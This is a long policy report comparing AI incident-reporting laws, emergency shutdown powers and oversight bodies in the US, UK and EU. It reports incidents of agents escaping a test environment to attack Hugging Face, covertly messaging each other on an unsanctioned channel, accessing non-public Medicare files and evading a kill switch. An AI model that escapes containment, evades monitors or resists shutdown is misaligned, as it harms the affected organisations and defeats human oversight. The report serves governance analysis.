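New York's original definition was much broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the change aligned key definitions with California's but kept New York's shorter deadline.

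The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so a theft of weights would count as soon as it happened. But the Act does not define "loss of control". An agent that leaves its test environment seems to fit the ordinary meaning, but a company could argue that it never lost control if it could still switch the agent off. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on containing models. A definition that expressly covers escapes from a test environment would remove the ambiguity.

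Moran's bill has the broadest definition. It covers any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or resist shutdown. It also covers some abilities, such as speeding up serious cyberattacks, even if nobody has used them. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers.

A definition this broad could produce too many reports to read. In OpenAI's replay of employee tasks, the monitor flagged about 630 cases of serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra per million tasks. A company whose agents did a million similar tasks a day might have to file hundreds of reports daily. The bill directs Commerce to avoid unnecessary burdens, so the department could perhaps accept a regular summary of minor cases and require separate reports only for serious ones.

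### Three incidents from 2026

Only SB 53 and the EU AI Act were in force when the following incidents happened. The dates for the two bills show when a report would have been due if the bills had been law and had covered the models involved.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (October 2026). SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody is known to have been hurt. Moran's bill probably would, since it covers attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". Under the FRONTIER Act, it depends on whether an agent that opens files without permission counts as out of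 its developer's control.

Either bill, if it covered the event, would have required a report before 10 September, but the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department. None of the five rules requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model has entered, although data-breach laws sometimes do. This omission is serious because the victim has the most urgent need to know.

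The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case. OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This looks like a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, so had the Act been in force, a report would have been due on 23 July, the day the bill was introduced.

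Moran's bill excludes behaviour only if it appears solely because a test was designed to elicit it and doesn't indicate how the model would act in normal use. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, but the test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company, so OpenAI would probably have had to report by 27 July.

SB 53 is again the hardest to apply, because the attack caused no known injury. The state could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. But using a forbidden channel isn't necessarily deception, and the state would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the state showed both, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August.

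On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The tests were misconfigured, so Anthropic could argue that the models were doing roughly what it had asked, only against real targets. This makes "loss of control" less certain than in OpenAI's case. The exclusion for tests in Moran's bill might also help Anthropic, but it doesn't extend to dangerous abilities, so the breaches could still be reportable as evidence of a dangerous hacking ability.

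The due dates depend on when Anthropic learned of each breach. A report on 30 July would have met the FRONTIER Act's deadline only if Anthropic's first grounds for believing there had been an incident arose on or after 27 July. Under Moran's bill, the cutoff would be 23 July.

| Incident | When the developer learned | SB 53 | EU code, if it applies | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
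| Medicare files, 18 June | August | Probably no report | 6 August to 5 September | 8 August to 7 September | 4 August to 3 September, if it counts |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Probably no report; otherwise 4 August | 25 July | 27 July | 23 July |
| Three organisations, from April | Depends on the breach | Probably no report; otherwise 15 days after discovery | 5 days after awareness | 7 days after reasonable belief, if it counts | 72 hours after reasonable belief, if it counts |

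The EU dates are based on treating each event as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. It is unclear how far European duties cover attacks on organisations outside Europe, or models that a developer is still testing internally. California's law was written for these companies, but it probably did not require a report of any of the three incidents.

### Why the start of the clock matters

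A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose agents at two hypothetical companies break into outside systems on 1 March, and both events count as incidents under SB 53. One company reviews its agents' logs every day, finds the problem on 2 March and must report it by 17 March. The other reviews its logs every three months, finds the problem on 1 June and has until 16 June. Both companies can comply with the law despite the difference, and a company that keeps no logs may never discover anything to report.

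New York and the two federal bills partly solve this by starting the reporting period when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If an engineer finds clear signs of a break-in on a Monday, the company can't gain three weeks by having its lawyers debate whether the event was an "incident". However, New York requires a report within 72 hours of either deciding that an incident has occurred or learning the relevant facts, so a company could argue that it may use the later date. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by using only the date on which the developer learned the facts.

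If the reporting period starts only when a developer learns of an incident, a developer that never collects the facts has no deadline. Regulators can prevent this by starting the period when a reasonably careful developer would have found the incident, so that ignorance is an excuse only for developers that made a proper effort to find out. American rules on health records already do this. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation knew of it or would have known through reasonable diligence.

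Developers could fairly object that almost any failure looks easy to spot in hindsight, and that nobody has agreed how closely a company should watch its agents. Regulators could answer this by specifying the monitoring they expect, such as keeping records of agents' network activity and reviewing them within seven days. If a proper review would have revealed the Medicare access, and companies had a further 72 hours to report, OpenAI's deadline would have been 28 June. A company that carried out the review but missed a well-hidden intrusion would not be late.

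SB 53 addresses a small part of this problem. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the state can fine the developer for not following that framework. But, as with compliance audits, a developer can easily comply if it commits to little in its framework.

Penalties also affect how quickly companies report. For a first report that is 30 days late, the maximum fine is $1 million in California or New York. It could reach $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under Moran's bill, because both bills count each day as a separate violation. The two state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

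### Who sees the reports

California has not published how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Companies and members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. CalMatters (2025) reported that people cannot obtain the reports through public records requests, and that even the versions shared with lawmakers and the governor may be redacted. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

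So few events meet the definition that that summary could contain no incidents even if every company obeyed the law. A low number is therefore not evidence that frontier AI had a safe year. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report may describe a weakness that other systems share. But this justifies delaying publication more than withholding the report permanently. Officials could publish the cause of an incident once a fix is available, so that other developers can check their own systems.

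The reports may also contain too little for recipients to learn from. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Moran's bill would also require companies to report known causes, such as a failed safeguard, and to send updates as they learn more. These requirements seem more useful than a shorter deadline, because a company rarely understands an incident within 72 hours.

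Several governments may want a report on the same event. California and New York can each accept a federal report instead of a state one if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict as their own. A seven-day federal deadline could satisfy California but probably not New York. The FRONTIER Act's July text would go further by barring new state obligations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names both state laws among the bar's targets.

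### Protecting those who report

Companies have reasons to hide incidents, so governments also need to hear from employees. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report.

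These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of a break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of protected recipients includes the attorney general and federal authorities but not the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee who uses the state's incident portal may also have to rely on the general law.

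New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts included them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The FRONTIER Act has none either. Employees could report through its confidential channel, which would be open to the public, but the bill would not protect their jobs if their employer found out.

Moran's bill instead protects the developer that files a report. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer, and governments could not use the information in it to regulate or penalise the developer. Governments could still use the information to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. Victims could also sue using evidence obtained independently, such as the developer's original logs.

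This would make companies more willing to report honestly, but the protection is generous because it applies even if the developer caused serious harm through recklessness. A regulator that learned of a dangerous practice from a report might be able to stop the immediate danger but not penalise the company, unless it found the same facts elsewhere.

### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

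In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts may call the person who filed a report for details. They remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

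People use NASA's aviation incident reporting system partly because it protects them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA normally does not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent violation may not qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because filing is voluntary, the reports can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, but they can reveal one before it causes deaths.

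Near-miss reports matter for AI because only a small share of failures may lead to serious harm. If one failure in 200 does, a government that receives reports only of serious harm will get its first report after an average of 200 failures. If it also received near-miss reports, it could start learning from the first failure.

Moran's bill is the only one of the five rules with an explicit category for near misses, and the category is narrow. It covers an event that was likely to pose a serious risk but was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as luck. If a developer accidentally left a safety classifier off for two days and nobody happened to misuse the model, that could count. If two safeguards failed and a third blocked a request for help with a biological weapon, the event would not count, because one of the developer's safeguards worked. Other developers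 using similar safeguards would still want to know that two had failed.

The bill also applies the same protection to near misses and disasters, whereas aviation treats them differently. Airlines must notify federal investigators of an accident immediately, and reporting it to NASA gives nobody immunity. An AI law could likewise require reports of serious incidents without shielding the company from penalties. It could also offer a separate, protected channel for both engineers and companies to report near misses.

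Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. A report of a near miss on a runway could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Even without names, a report that a large group of agents had escaped from a hacking test would probably identify the developer to others in the industry. The body that runs the reporting channel might have to hold back some details or combine several cases before publishing them, so other developers would learn from them later.

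## Orders to restrict, suspend or withdraw a system

An incident report may convince officials that they must stop a model immediately. No American law on frontier AI gives them that power, which is why the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. In a commentary on the FRONTIER Act's June draft, the Institute for Law & AI argued that, even if the danger was real, the government had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. The institute wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

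### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July text before the US House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act on an IVO's referral or on other evidence.

The process starts with a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer then gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary can issue a provisional order immediately, but must explain the urgency in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days.

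A final order requires a full written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. If Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The longest possible sequence without a renewal looks like this:

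| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for deciding a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses; last day to replace it with a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

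Three renewals of 90 days each would keep the model off the market until day 405. A developer can shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing early, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. If the developer requests the hearing on day 1 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the order lapses on day 38.

The Secretary also has a strong reason to meet the deadline. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after deciding any request for a hearing. If the Secretary is still undecided on day 45, the restrictions end, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

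At the hearing, Commerce must share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill doesn't define. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful or arbitrary.

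The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. Once the developer meets them, the Secretary must end the restrictions.

### What counts as imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, a model could pose a "present" risk even if no disaster is likely for years. A Secretary could use this reading to act early, but a developer would argue in court that it makes "imminent" meaningless.

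The bill's threshold for possible harm, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, still applies and is a stricter limit. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the bill gives the government information about many events but lets it act only on very large ones. After July's attack on Hugging Face, for example, the Secretary would have had to show that the same agents could plausibly do far more damage than they had done.

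### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to prepare for an order. They would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The rules could also require gentler measures, such as slowing the model or disabling one ability.

The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps only after a "covered incident". Under the bill, an incident counts even without harm if a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator never intended (loss of control), sabotages a shutdown instruction, or conceals its actions from a monitor. Other unintended conduct counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

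These triggers are much lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, but they exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion covered it. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. Congress could settle the question by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

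The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order, so Homeland Security never has to renew its case for keeping the model off. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if it gets no answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, which gives it access to a court sooner than the FRONTIER Act would.

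The two bills could also conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to Section 8. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so if Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order that relied on the danger of a future catastrophe.

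The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have promised a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Sara Jacobs's office. They also promise due process, but they have not published a text, so nobody can yet compare the bill's deadlines or appeals with those of the other bills.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself and would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to do so, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so this need not be slow, but they would need technical evidence that officials may not yet have. The proposal also comes from a company that has already had its models stopped. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November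 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also called for the government to have authority to block models deemed unsafe after independent testing.

### The European Commission's power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

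The Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate" and doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. This gives it much more discretion than either American bill gives the government. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises from the company legally binding, so it may often get changes without restricting the model. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

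Article 93 applies to the European market, so a restriction could keep a model from European customers while its American developer continued to train it, use it internally and sell it elsewhere.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Length of an order | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | No limit | Bill |
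| SAFE AI Act | Not yet public | Not yet public | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not reported | Private draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | No fixed limit | In force |

Nobody has used the American powers to suspend or shut down models, because the proposals for them have yet to become law, as Tam noted in late November in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model under Article 93 in its first four months of enforcement.

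### Whether a company would rather pay

Defying an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion a year for a single continuing violation. That is about 9 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue run rate, which The Business Times put at over $40 billion in August 2026 in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*.

At that rate OpenAI earns about $110 million a day. If the forbidden model brought in 30 percent of its revenue, obeying would cost it $33 million a day in lost sales, more than three times the penalty. Shutting the model down would save some computing costs, but if the fine were the only sanction, paying it might still be more profitable than obeying. The Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, is also less than the lost sales. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, Europe's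 maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would reach that amount after 120 days.

The FRONTIER Act's other penalties are harder to treat as a business expense. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Attorney General could also ask the district court to enforce the order, and the court would have to do so once the government showed a violation. Executives who still refused to comply would be defying a judge as well. The Kill Switch Act provides for civil lawsuits but has no prison term.

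Penalties matter only if the government can detect a violation. Outsiders would quickly notice if a public chatbot stayed online, but not if a company kept using a suspended model in its own laboratory. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to verify compliance, for instance through an inspection. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act includes no power to inspect, although Commerce could order an extra assessment of a top-tier company by an IVO.

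### What an order can stop

When a developer hosts a model, every request goes through servers that it or a cloud partner controls. The developer can reject requests, cancel customers' access keys and stop the programs that run the model. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June showed that a company can do this quickly even for a very widely used product.

A developer can also stop training and internal use, but the model's weights remain on its computers. Deleting them would destroy evidence, and the Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve them after an order. Officials therefore have to guard against the company quietly resuming work and against theft of the weights.

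The off switch may fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before staff stopped it manually. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down but does not expressly require drills. Regularly testing the switch on agents doing real tasks would give better evidence that it works. Even a successful shutdown does not undo what the model has already done, such as placing malicious code on someone else's computers.

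Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order could stop it from offering more downloads, but could not stop people from using copies already made. An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them to get around it. It does not bind other people who have copies, and someone who stole the weights would ignore an order anyway. Europe's power to demand a "recall" has the same limit.

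The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs after the order. This would stop a developer from making a small change and releasing the model under another name. But it would not stop an independent company that had already trained its own model on those outputs.

The Kill Switch Act covers even less, applying only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar connection and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill appears not to cover a company that only publishes weights or keeps its model entirely in-house.

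### Customers who depend on the model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records, and officials discover that the same model can attack power grids. A complete shutdown would deprive the hospital of the tool, even though it did nothing to create the danger. A narrower order could block hacking requests, or limit access to customers whose identity the developer has checked, and leave the hospital's service running. The FRONTIER Act allows orders limited to particular people, uses or means of access. The Kill Switch Act requires an order to be proportionate to the incident.

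The Kill Switch Act does more for customers. Companies would have to notify users of an order as far as practicable, and Homeland Security would have to consider requiring a way to move them to a backup or an earlier version of the model. When writing the rules, it would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But an earlier version might have the same fault, and a hospital that uses the model to summarise records would need time to check that the earlier version does so accurately. The FRONTIER Act has no similar duties towards customers, and only the developer can request the expedited hearing. Adding a duty to warn users would be an easy improvement.

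Businesses can reduce the damage by arranging an alternative supplier in advance. Tam advises them to review their contracts with AI developers and restrict what their AI systems are allowed to do.

Foreign customers have a further worry because an order can apply only to certain categories of people. The day before the Kill Switch Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Governments that fear suddenly losing access may prefer open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

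### The risk of political misuse

Political misuse of the kind the Center for American Progress warned of would be harder under Section 8 than it was in June 2026. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, inform Congress of every order within three days and publish final orders, with some redactions. The rule against restricting models by other means would also limit the use of export controls as a substitute. But that rule applies only when the government relies in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as a foreign country's access to the model.

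The bill's safeguards are weakest for provisional orders. A provisional order need not be published, and no court can review it until the Secretary issues a final order. An exception allows earlier claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it may not cover a claim that the Secretary misused a valid power against one company. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the company may never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

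An administration could therefore keep a new model off the market for up to 45 days without having to defend the decision in court. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 were both much shorter. The ban on repeating a provisional order without new facts prevents a series of delays, but a company could still lose much of its lead during a single one.

Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic proposes, would largely close this gap but could delay a response to an attack already under way. Congress could instead let the Secretary act immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within a week. A company facing a politically motivated order would then wait days for a court instead of more than six weeks. Lau and colleagues don't mention any change to the emergency orders in Trahan's revision, so this weakness may remain in the next version of the bill.

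## Which institutions would run the system

Officials who sign emergency orders, license auditors or read incident reports must be able to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. No American agency yet has both this ability and clear legal power to act on what it finds.

An institution that oversees advanced AI needs technical staff whom AI companies would pay much more. The staff need access to models before release, including versions without safeguards, and some need security clearances because evidence about weapons is often secret. The institution needs legal power so that companies can't refuse to cooperate, and enough money to repeat expensive tests. It also has to be independent of the companies and of politicians who want a particular answer.

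Some of an oversight agency's needs conflict. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them, so an agency that hires for skill may lose some independence. Security clearances let testers see more but limit what they can tell the public.

### CAISI

CAISI has the most relevant experience in the American government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

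Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives the budget as $15 million. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan that CAISI receives over two years from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads (an illustrative figure), $15 million would employ 50 people and leave nothing for computing power.

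The June 2026 House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. A narrower bill from Jay Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law but authorise only $20 million a year, because a House rule held the committee to a ceiling. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

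More money would help with recruitment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more elsewhere, and suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty". This would keep CAISI's expertise current, but someone who expects to return to the industry in two years has a reason not to offend it.

CAISI's lack of authority is a bigger problem than its budget. Neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Senior officials, business leaders and the president's former AI adviser competed to shape that decision.

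CAISI also has little protection from politicians. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor left after three months, and the head of NIST has run the office since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In October it planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

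Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, while others fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Both could be right. Ending publication is the more serious change, because outsiders can no longer compare the testers' findings with the government's decisions.

Sexton still considers CAISI an obvious candidate to run a compulsory review. Companies would know whom they were dealing with, and CAISI could use classified information more easily than a private auditor. It also sits in the same department as the bureau that enforces export controls. But he warns that agencies can take years over decisions that AI companies need within months, and that a president could use the power over releases for other purposes. CAISI's experience in 2026 is a reason to take the second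 warning seriously.

### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has the clearances and hacking expertise that CAISI struggles to get. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director use classified tests to decide which models the voluntary process covers, but it doesn't let the NSA forbid a release.

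The NSA would be much better at testing models' cyber abilities than at approving models. Biology is outside its main expertise, and its budget and staff numbers are secret. It also has a conflict of interest, because it uses software vulnerabilities to spy. A model that finds vulnerabilities could be valuable to the NSA for as long as nobody else has it, so a company might reasonably ask whether the NSA's advice to delay a release was about safety.

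The administration has moved further towards treating AI as a national security matter. In October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its members include a senior Pentagon official and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that this approach favours secrecy and executive discretion, and that it overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

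### A new office in Commerce, or a new department

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on emergency orders and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, appoint the Under Secretary. The appointment would therefore not need Senate approval, and an Under Secretary who disagreed with the Secretary about a model would be in a weak position.

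The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, which may conflict with stopping a profitable product. Congress has separated such roles before. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1996 it removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation.

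Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. Energy looks most suitable for testing, since it has supercomputers and long experience with weapons secrets. But it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI there wouldn't remove every conflict of interest.

Trahan's revision could give the office in Commerce more independence. At the start of December she had not yet published the text that would show who appoints the office's head and how the office gets its money.

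Congress could instead create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its secretary would sit in the cabinet, and the department would have no older mission to balance against safety. But a new department takes years to work well. The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies when it opened in 2003, and the Government Accountability Office put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes that year. The president could also dismiss an AI secretary at any time.

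A commission has more formal protection from presidential control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025 without giving a cause, so Congress can't assume that this structure would keep a commission independent of the president.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI is a strong tester but has no power to forbid AI systems. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press reports that its budget is about eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ because only one comparison includes the loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The institute's website has put its technical staff at more than 100.

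Funding appears to affect how many vulnerabilities these bodies find. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. Companies choose what to include in these documents, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the two bodies' work.

UK AISI also has close links to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 it appointed an interim director who had worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These links help its findings reach people who can act on them, but tie it closely to the government of the day. Labour promised new legislation on frontier AI before it took office in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) noted a year later that none had followed, and proposed a flexible regulator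 for the most advanced AI development.

The EU AI Office comes closest to combining testing with legal power. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The European Commission, the office's parent body, can then restrict the model or impose a fine. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators. The office also has to promote AI in Europe, and the EU has no intelligence agency like the NSA to help it with secret evidence.

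| Institution | Can it test models? | Can it forbid a release? | Money and staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, if companies agree | No | About $15 million a year, including a loan | No legal authority; little protection from the White House |
| NSA | Yes, in secret | No | Secret | Outsiders can't check its decisions |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (bill) | Mostly through licensed verifiers | No, but the Secretary could | Office doesn't exist yet | Close to a department that promotes business |
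| UK AISI | Yes, if companies agree | No | About $80–90 million a year; over 100 technical staff | No legal authority |
| EU AI Office | Yes, and it can demand access | Yes, through the Commission | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Few specialists for a very wide job |

There is a good case for keeping testers separate from the officials who can forbid a release. Companies may show more to testers who can't punish them, and testers who didn't approve a model have no decision to defend if it later proves dangerous. American aviation has a similar separation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't write rules or fine airlines, and it often criticises the Federal Aviation Administration, which can do both.

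The decision-makers might ignore the testers, as they seem to have done with CAISI in June. A law could reduce this risk by requiring them to publish the testers' conclusions, with any secrets removed, and to explain every decision that departs from those conclusions.

### Regulatory capture and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to put the interests of the industry it regulates ahead of the public's. It can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or give way to politicians whom the companies have lobbied.

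Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish between strong and weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than none. Critics of AI licensing often cite capture as a reason to have no regulator, but that conclusion follows only if they can show that the capture would be strong.

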